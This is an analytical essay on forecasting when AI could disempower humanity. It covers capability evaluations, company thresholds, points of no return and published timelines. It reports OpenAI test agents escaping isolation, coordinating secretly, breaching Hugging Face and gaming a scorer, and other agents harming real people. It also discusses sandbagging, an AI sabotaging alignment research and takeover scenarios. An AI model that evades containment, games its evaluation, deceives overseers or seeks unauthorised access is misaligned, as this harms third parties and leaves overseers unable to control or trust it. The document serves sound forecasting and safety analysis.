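METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task they can complete without help. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance. A simple curve of this kind is

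p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of 12 hours refers to human working time, and the model itself may take much less or more.

To locate the horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a human eight hours or longer. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of tasks that take 16 hours, and those are the longest tasks available. Its horizon is 144 hours if k is 1 and 48 hours if k is 2. Without longer tasks, METR can't tell which is right.

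METR therefore warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, and that lower values could also be very uncertain. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

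In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new assessment with much longer tasks. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit applied to the old tasks, but the same problem will return as models approach the limit of the new ones.

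The models did worse when success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that tried to take over would constantly face decisions whose results it couldn't check quickly, such as which ally to trust or when to stop hiding.

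An AI attempting a takeover would also face opponents. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR's original tasks involved no other agents and rarely penalized mistakes or required a model to use scarce resources well, limits METR had itself acknowledged. Ability at long software tasks is clearly not enough for a takeover, but an AI that couldn't carry out a week's work would struggle to run one. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will become an existential threat.

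Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software and research. If that ratio still held, a model with a 40-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 24 minutes to an hour for using a computer by sight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* presents data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, which also show much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. A forecaster who uses METR's trend to predict when disempowerment will happen needs to explain how software tasks relate to the rest of what a takeover requires.

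### What company thresholds measure

AI companies use tests like these to decide when a model needs stronger protection. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

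On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach this level. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Reaching the threshold changed the safeguards OpenAI required but didn't prevent the release.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test by the security company Irregular, found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws but failed against fully hardened targets. AISI's researchers later said that the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Both findings can be correct, because the targets differed and "hardened" has no single meaning.

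Anthropic's thresholds include one for AI research and one for how much a model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model could cross the weapons threshold by helping a small group kill millions, which would be a catastrophe but would leave the survivors in control of their future.

The research threshold concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. That is her reading of the company's policy, and outsiders can't fully check it because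 Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Even if she is right, the threshold measures how fast AI is improving, not what it could do to people who resisted it.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and a model's ability to undermine human control. The last of these is the closest of the company thresholds to a disempowerment milestone. But an AI could evade its developer's monitoring and still be unable to defeat a government that found out.

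| Threshold | What it measures | What disempowerment would also require |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Attacking well-protected computer systems without human guidance | Keeping control once defenders respond, and securing physical resources |
| Anthropic, weapons | Helping people make chemical or biological weapons | Lasting control over the survivors, or no survivors |
| Anthropic, AI research | Greatly accelerating progress in AI | Turning better AI into control over people and resources |
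| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Several dangerous abilities, including undermining human control of a model | Overcoming governments and other AI systems, not just the developer's checks |

All of these thresholds are meant to trigger precautions before a disaster, so companies set them well below the ability to take over. A model that has crossed none of them is therefore unlikely to be able to take over, provided the tests were good and covered the route it would use.

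### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later explained that the models had reduced safeguards and that the one mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

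Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

The incident is strongest as evidence about opportunity. The agents escaped their test environment and gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Unauthorised communication between agents had begun in May. The incident supports Stix and colleagues' suspicion that capable AI can get around restrictions. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect cautious organisations to use several layers of protection,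 because OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards.

The agents' motive was much narrower than taking over the world. The investigators found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, as Greenblatt (2026) summarises. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026) in July, had instead described them as looking for the test's answers.

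An AI pursuing a high score has little reason to govern a country. But the incident shows that AI may seek access it was never given, even for a modest goal, because the access helps with the task. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The evidence about motive is incomplete, since about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed and their investigation didn't cover the behaviour in May.

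As for capability, the agents found and used a previously unknown software flaw, and hundreds of them coordinated for several days. Karnofsky's argument assumes that copies of an AI would coordinate, and many did so here without being told to. But about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every copy will take the same side.

The agents did not have to hold territory, run a power station or withstand a determined response from governments. People regained control, but the agents weren't trying to prevent it, so the outcome is weak evidence of how an actual takeover attempt by the same agents would have ended.

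Other developers and testers have had similar problems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of its own cyber tests took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluation work at the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Such restrictions make tests safer but can make the results less representative of what a model could do outside the test environment.

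### Adding up the parts

A single score combining all these results can hide whether a weakness would prevent a model from disempowering humanity. Suppose a forecaster gives a model 100 for hacking, 100 for persuasion, 60 for long projects and 0 for maintaining the machines it runs on. The model can't keep a takeover going unless people do the maintenance, but the zero may hardly matter if it can persuade or force enough of them to do so. The average score is 65 whether or not it can.

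Multiplying a model's scores on single-skill tests doesn't show how often it will complete a long task. In April, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test one skill at a time. If it had the same chance at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, independently of the others, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. It finished in 3 of 10, which under the same assumptions would require a success rate of about 96% at each step.

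The calculation fails partly because some steps were easier than the expert-level tasks, and partly because a model can retry a step or find another way round it. In a takeover, opponents could close off those alternatives once they noticed the attack. A forecaster therefore needs to consider how a model's abilities would work together in a particular attempt, and AISI's simulated networks test this better than its single-skill tasks do.

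A perfect score on a single test can also be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The perfect score shows only that the original test had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

### What a failed test can show

People make the opposite mistake when they treat a failed test as proof that a model can't do something. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems. AISI warned against concluding that AI wasn't yet able to attack such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and so had hardly been tested on the industrial part. The newer version finished the whole attack soon afterwards.

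Even a fair test may include too few attempts. A model with a 26% chance of success will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that its chance is close to zero. A success rate of one in four could be enough for a takeover, and Greenblatt's original definition requires roughly that rate.

Testers also limit how much work a model can do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its first two networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker could pay for more tokens, build better tools for the model or have a person guide it. The model might also perform badly on purpose, as Critch and Krueger feared.

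Failures are still useful evidence when testers give a model every reasonable advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at Zero Energy under the same conditions in which both Astra models succeeded, which is good evidence that it is a weaker attacker than they are. Failing again with a larger budget, expert help and many more attempts would be much better evidence of inability. A forecaster who relies on a failed test should say which of these advantages the testers tried, and should lower her confidence as newer models and better tools appear.

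## Choosing which date to forecast

Test results help a forecaster judge how close AI is to a threshold, but she still has to choose which date to forecast. She can forecast when somebody could build AI capable of disempowering humanity, when such AI exists, when people lose the ability to change the outcome, or when a takeover happens. These dates can be years apart, and they don't always come in that order.

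### Four dates on one timeline

Suppose that by 2033 hardware and known methods are good enough for a rich company to train an AI capable of taking over, though none does. In 2035 one company trains such an AI and keeps it on isolated computers. By 2037 the company has connected it to power grids and weapons, and people could no longer remove it, though it doesn't take over until 2040.

The gap between the first two dates depends on what people decide. Companies may build such AI as soon as they can, or governments may stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence, is an attempt to widen such a gap. Forecasters can use trends in hardware and methods to estimate when building the AI will become possible, but to estimate when it will exist, they also have to predict whether people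 will choose to build it.

Parts of the order are fixed. Call the four dates F (feasible), X (exists), R (point of no return) and K (takeover). Leaving aside lucky takeovers by weaker AI,

F ≤ X ≤ K and R ≤ K.

The point of no return can't come after a takeover, because a takeover is by definition lasting. But it can come before or after the other two dates, as these invented histories show.

| What happens | Feasible | Exists | Point of no return | Takeover |
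|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company gives its AI too much access | 2033 | 2035 | 2037 | 2040 |
| The AI industry becomes too influential for governments to restrain | 2033 | 2035 | 2030 | 2040 |
| The AI escapes and wins within months of its training | 2033 | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Governments agree on a ban that lasts | 2033 | Never | Never | Never |

The technology and the takeover have the same dates in the first two histories, but people in the first have seven more years to prevent the takeover.

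### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the date that matters for plans is the point of no return, the day when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to significantly reduce the risk. He often discussed careers with people who reasoned that a plan was pointless if AI would take over before the plan produced results. He agreed with this reasoning but thought their deadline was too late, because the outcome may be settled long before AI takes over. He credited Toby Ord with the same point about existential risks in general. For example, the worst effects of climate change could arrive long after the last chance to prevent them.

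Kokotajlo gives three scenarios. In one, a laboratory has a superhuman AI that it keeps confined because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy unaligned AI, and the only thing that could oppose it is the first laboratory's AI, which is also unaligned. The conquest may take years, but people are already unable to prevent it while the first AI is still confined.

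In another scenario, no powerful AI exists yet. Many weak, narrow systems are spreading through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than safety methods. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power. People then wish they had done more research earlier, or built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

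In the remaining scenario, AI is good only at persuasion. Ideological factions with more money and data use it so effectively that no one can convince companies and governments to take AI risk seriously anymore. Alternatively, the people working on the risk may start fighting with one another or become worse at finding good plans.

The case of the confined AI is the most convincing of these, since its rivals are close to deployment and little time remains for anything to change. This case still assumes that no government will stop the rivals by force. The other two cases depend on the bad politics lasting until capable AI arrives, which could take decades. In the meantime, a serious accident might weaken the opposition to regulation, and public debate might recover.

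The date also depends on whose loss of influence the forecast covers. If a few hundred safety researchers quarrel, they may pass their own point of no return while governments can still shut down every large data centre. A forecast about humanity should cover everyone who might realistically act, and the forecaster should state that it does, because readers may otherwise mistake one group's loss of influence for everyone's.

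In a later edit, Kokotajlo separated points of no return that AI causes from those with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. AI forecasts should cover only the first kind, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider both. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will make her plan useless before she benefits from it, and an independent 5% chance that something else will, the total chance is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5%. She should use that figure for her own decision and 30% for a forecast about AI.

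The blogger Scott Alexander uses "point of no return" differently in *My AI Opinions* (2026). For him, it comes when humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Because his definition doesn't require the AI to actually want to eliminate humans, humanity could pass this point and live happily with a benevolent AI.

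Alexander's date can be later than Kokotajlo's, since a confined AI controls nothing and can't yet kill anyone. It can also be earlier, because people who couldn't defeat an AI might still be able to reduce the risk by influencing what it wants, for example by training its successor while it cooperates.

### Whether influence ends at any particular moment

A commenter on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* accepted that people have to act before a disaster but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world. If someone drops a one-kilogram ball, when it becomes too late to stop it from hitting the ground depends on what they would use to stop it. A net that can hold the ball at speeds of up to 49 metres a second works for the first five seconds of the fall, and a net twice as strong works for ten.

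The commenter also expected influence over AI to decline gradually. In the commenter's view, people lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some when Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work in 1960 to work on alignment. A future historian could record the day of a takeover, but could only summarise how much each earlier decision had mattered. The post acknowledges that influence may disappear over several years and may already be disappearing, but the commenter thought it treated this as an afterthought.

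Kokotajlo replied that he had meant influence relative to what people have now. Earlier losses don't count, however large, and the point of no return comes when the little influence that remains mostly dries up. His reply amounts to setting a threshold. If I(t) is people's influence at time t, and t₀ is the year of the forecast, the point of no return is the earliest date after which

I(t) ≤ f × I(t₀)

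always holds, where f is the fraction of today's influence that the forecaster considers too little to matter.

Suppose people's influence falls by 20% a year. It reaches half its present level after about three years and a tenth after about ten, so choosing f = 1/10 instead of f = ½ moves the date by seven years. The starting year has to stay fixed too. A forecaster who uses f = ½ and measures from the current year each time she updates her forecast will always put the point of no return about three years away, even after people have lost nearly all their influence.

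The choice of f matters much less if influence collapses suddenly. If a single event cuts influence from 90% of today's level to 5%, every f between 5% and 90% gives the same date. Influence could also rise for a while, because people will understand the problem better as AI develops, though they will have less time to act.

The commenter is right that the date depends on which actions people consider. But capability milestones also depend on which defences a forecaster assumes, so this is a reason to state the actions, not to abandon the date. Two people can argue about "the last year in which the major governments could shut down all large data centres", but not about "the last year in which anybody could do anything", since some extraordinarily lucky action might always work.

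### When people can switch AI off but won't

In a later essay, Gabriel Alfour, who writes about the geopolitics of AI, distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point comes when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn the systems off but won't, because economies, armed forces or romantic relationships depend on them. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and will be about as difficult to recover from.

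One reader thought the world had clearly passed the soft point already. Another mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying customers because the public liked it, so attachment to a model can affect a company's decisions. But bringing back a popular product is very different from being unable to switch off a dangerous one, and OpenAI had little reason to resist its customers.

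The main objection is that political will can come back. Alfour's essay also describes the soft point as the moment when too little geopolitical will remains to turn the systems off, and a commenter asked how something that fluctuates so much could have a point of no return. The commenter suggested that China's leader might decide superintelligence must be stopped and demand negotiations under threat of nuclear war. Mass unemployment might also bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy, although elections every four years may be too slow. The commenter admitted that none of these scenarios was pleasant and that any of them might fail to stop AI.

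Alfour replied that he meant a state in which companies and governments are so captive that no independent will to govern remains, not a temporary lack of interest in regulation. This answers the objection to the concept, but it makes the soft point very hard to identify, because a country that doesn't want to restrict AI may behave for years exactly like one that can no longer form that wish. The best available evidence is whether a change of opinion could still have an effect, through elections, courts and officials who can work without the AI systems in question.

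The closer the hard point is, the more it matters that political will has been lost. Suppose political will has a 10% chance of returning each year. If the hard point is five years away, the chance that it returns in time is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the hard point is fifteen years away, the chance is 79%. A forecaster who thinks political will might return should publish this probability and the date of the hard point, because calling the soft point final would hide the chance of recovery.

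### Which date suits which decision

People planning careers need to know when their work could still make a difference, so the point of no return is more useful to them than the date of a takeover. But treating it as a single deadline may be too simple. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) proposes that they consider when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and how much one person could affect those decisions in each period.

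The example is a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028, makes someone 40% more effective afterwards, and stops mattering after 2036. Greenblatt endorsed rough figures that put 15% of the importance of all decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Someone who starts work immediately can contribute in all three periods up to 2036 and scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. Someone who takes the degree misses the first period but scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better.

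The answer changes if one person can achieve more in the early years. This may be so because fewer people are working on the problem now, and because it is easier to tell which companies and politicians will matter if powerful AI comes soon. If a person has three times as much influence before 2029, starting immediately scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 against the same 63. By the proposal's own account, the multiplier of three may be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 favours starting work now.

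Some campaigners complain that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 for worse ones they can finish sooner, as if unfinished work had no value. Spreading importance over several periods avoids this mistake because each year of useful work adds to a project's score.

Safety researchers need results early enough for developers to use them before the point of no return. If a method takes three years to develop and two to spread, they have to start at least five years before that point. They may also care less about the date than about which kind of AI comes first. *My AI Opinions* points out that AI no smarter than the best human researchers might solve the alignment problem if developers ran millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries. If such AI arrives before any that could cause a point of no return, it might solve the problem in time.

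Alignment research may be unusually hard to automate, however, because some of it is philosophical and has no clear right answers to train on. A misaligned AI might also do the research badly on purpose. Alexander answers that such an AI would want its successor to share its own aims, so it would have to do good research in secret while giving people false results, and people might catch it. A safety researcher should therefore estimate both the date of the point of no return and the chance that AIs able to do useful alignment research arrive before it.

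Security rules should be based on the date when capable AI first exists, in line with RAND's advice to time security to a capability's first appearance inside a company. A thief can copy a model as soon as training ends, even if the developer never releases it. If good security takes two years to install and there is a serious chance of capable AI by 2033, the company has to start installing it by 2031. Waiting for signs of a point of no return would be a mistake, because the theft might cause it. For a ban on building such AI, the feasibility date matters more, because from then on officials have to watch everyone who has enough hardware.

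Governments need emergency powers, such as the authority to shut down models and data centres, before the hard point of no return, and they have to pass the laws while they still have the will. One proposal is to build the legal and technical means for an international halt now, so that governments can use them later if they want to. This would be especially useful after a "warning shot", Alexander's term for an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic. He sees a 50% chance of one before the point of no return. A government that already had the powers could act within days, while public support was strong.

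Strong evidence that capable AI exists would be a better trigger for the powers than an attempted takeover, because an AI that weighs its chances may not try until it expects to win. But a leader could use control over every data centre to stage the kind of coup that Forethought describes, so legislatures should put a time limit on the powers and keep the ability to revoke them.

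## Published estimates of when AI could disempower humanity

Very few people have published an estimate of when AI could disempower humanity. Most forecasters date an easier milestone, such as automated AI research, and others estimate the chance that AI will actually take over or kill everyone. These estimates answer different questions, though journalists often present them as answers to the same one. A forecaster who expects automated AI research in 2027 may still think that AI won't be able to overpower governments until the 2040s, or that it will never try.

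### The capacity itself

Dung argues that AI will disempower humanity, and one of his premises is that people will be able to build AI capable of it by 2100. He chose the year as a compromise between a later date, which would make the argument easier to accept, and an earlier one, which would make the conclusion more urgent. He means it as a deadline rather than a best guess, and he gives no probability. He bases the premise partly on Cotra's projection that the computing power available for training the largest models will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He accepts that a nuclear war or a similar disaster could stop that growth.

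In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates when AI could reach a point of no return, after which people couldn't stop a hostile AI, so his estimate concerns the capacity to disempower humanity. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives a 25% chance that the point of no return follows AGI in under 3 years, 50% in under 10 and 75% in under 50.

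Adding the two medians gives 2044, but if the two estimates are independent, his chance of passing the point of no return by then is below 50%. If AGI arrives by 2034, the gap can last at most 18 years, and he gives less than a 75% chance of that. If AGI arrives between 2034 and 2044, the gap has to be under 10 years, which has a 50% chance. The total is therefore at most

0.50 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.50,

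and in practice lower. Alexander's single most likely story is faster, with AGI in 2031 and the point of no return in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He calls his estimate of the gap "hand-wavey". He thinks the point of no return probably requires superhuman AI in wide use, or a much stronger superintelligence with an unknown amount of use, and he roughly combined his guesses about those. AI that was extremely persuasive might get there sooner.

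Some much earlier dates appeared in November 2026. The blogger Zvi reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Zvi was summarizing a podcast, and "potential" could mean almost any probability. Zvi himself considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027. A day later, he wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued and nobody slowed down. Such an AI would also have to stay in control afterwards to disempower humanity.

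Greenblatt and Kokotajlo helped define these thresholds, but their best-known forecasts are for when AI will automate AI research. In 2025, Greenblatt said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that an AI takeover would become plausible by several routes "pretty quickly" after AI automated the work of an AI company. He added that a takeover attempt at the moment of automation would probably not have that high a chance of success. His dates for automation are therefore rough earliest dates for AI capable of takeover, which would follow after an unknown delay.

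OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence could arrive this decade. That implies a date when AI could disempower humanity only if, as Bostrom argued, a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control.

### The takeover itself

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains the best-known date for a takeover. Its co-author Eli Lifland explained it in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, the leading American company comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. The company's AI then helps to improve itself and becomes superintelligent about a year after automating coding. When staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment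 research, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down.

In one ending the committee keeps racing. From 2028 the AIs build robots that build more robots, and by 2030 they run nearly everything, although people may still formally approve decisions. That year the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method, which happens to work. Lifland says the authors couldn't write a realistic version in which people had enough time to be confident of success.

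The AIs in the first ending wait to take over until they can almost certainly survive without people. They do so in 2030 but could probably have succeeded earlier. Even if every event in the scenario happens on schedule, 2030 may therefore be a year or two later than the date when AIs become capable of disempowering humanity.

Lifland says the authors tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and to choose the most likely answer to the biggest questions. They considered many of the details unlikely. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to AIs having the particular goals they have in the story. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing in 2024, but was somewhat later by publication. Lifland's median for broadly superhuman AI was about 2031. All of the authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for AI to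 automate nearly all human work, or come close to it.

The most likely year for an event can come well before the median. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance and every later year less than that, yet still think it 80% likely that the event will happen after 2027. Lifland also points out that a story made only of likely events is too smooth. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any particular month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

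Max Harms made a similar point in 2025 when he reviewed the scenario for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In the timeline he considered most likely, humanity mostly loses control of the Earth in 2028. But he thought the median was probably around 2030 or 2031, because wars, trade restrictions and new laws can delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. He also said that neither he nor anyone associated with the scenario was more than 95% sure of transformative AI within twenty years.

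In September 2026, Anthropic researchers publicly warned of a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote: "No other human activity poses this level of danger." The warning specifies an outcome and a deadline, but "non-zero" could mean one in a million or nine in ten. The warning conveys how worried the researchers are, but it can't be compared with a numerical forecast.

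Many other well-known people have estimated "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, without giving a date. Axios lists estimates including about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Amodei and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20%, but says any such number is a wild guess. Some of these people mean extinction, and others include a loss of control. The 10% median in the AI Impacts survey doesn't come with a year either.

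*My AI Opinions* more usefully links the capacity to disempower humanity to the event itself. Given companies' current safety efforts, Alexander puts the probability at 20% that whichever AIs pass the point of no return first will aim to wipe out humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in another way, such as by a cruel regime or a war on the way to superintelligence. The chance of either outcome is therefore 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. He expects humanity to pass the point of no return and probably be all right afterwards.

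### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, so it is possible to see which evidence changed them. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December 2025, it tracks five milestones:

- An automated coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can fully automate AI research. It chooses and interprets experiments as well as the best human researcher does.
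- A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best researcher from the median one.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional.

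None of these definitions mentions resistance, physical resources or staying in control. Later updates also use an easier test for the automated coder, which is whether a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A company could prefer AI alone to engineers alone and still get more done with both, so an AI can pass this test before it makes engineers unnecessary.

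The model that accompanied *AI 2027* put the median for a superhuman coder, an earlier name for much the same milestone as the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and gave 2030 as his own estimate. By December 2025, a revised model had made the group's dates roughly three to five years later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. Lifland then gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He also gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the automated coder, and a 30% chance that it would follow within one.

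AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon brought the dates forward again, moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, as Kokotajlo (2026) reports. One reason was that METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by log₂(3) × 4, or about six months.

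In August the group added a method that doesn't require anyone to guess the necessary time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A factor of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the excess over 1:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D),

where u₀ is today's uplift and D is the time the excess takes to double. If AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and D is six months, they will be five times as fast in 18 months. The forecaster still has to decide how large a speed-up corresponds to an automated coder. The new method made the group more confident but changed its dates only slightly.

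METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed had a much larger effect in November. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest of the group, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

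They published the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion. METR's estimate also ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for the same share in each case, the part due to AI ranges from about 1.2 to 2.4. *AI 2027* had assumed 1.5 for early 2026, so real progress would be behind the scenario at the bottom of that range.

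Zvi thinks it was right to move the dates earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He complains that people who had followed Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports should have changed their minds months earlier. Headlines make the forecasts sound less uncertain than they are. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, for Defense One, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". That is an early possibility, and superintelligence comes after the superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027.

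### Greenblatt's dates for automated research

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to largely automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which puts his median at about 2033. He was forecasting when the capability would exist, whether or not anyone used it.

By the middle of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt had moved his forecast forward by two or three years. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026), he expected AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, and AI to beat people at every job around 2033. But he also said that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the second milestone within about a year.

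These answers are consistent because the gap between the median dates of two events can differ from the median gap between the events. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, research is automated in 2029 and AI beats people at every job in 2030. In the second, the dates are 2031 and 2035, and in the third, 2032 and 2033. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, two years apart, but the median gap is one year because the gap is one year in two of the three futures. Someone who adds a typical delay to a published date for automated research can therefore get a different date for AI beating people at every job than the forecaster gave.

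Greenblatt also said that in his most likely timeline, the risk from misaligned AI becomes extremely serious about three years after the interview, or around 2029. This is the closest he comes to giving a date for the danger. It is earlier than his median for automated research because he puts the most likely time before the median, as *AI 2027* does.

### Older forecasts, markets and surveys

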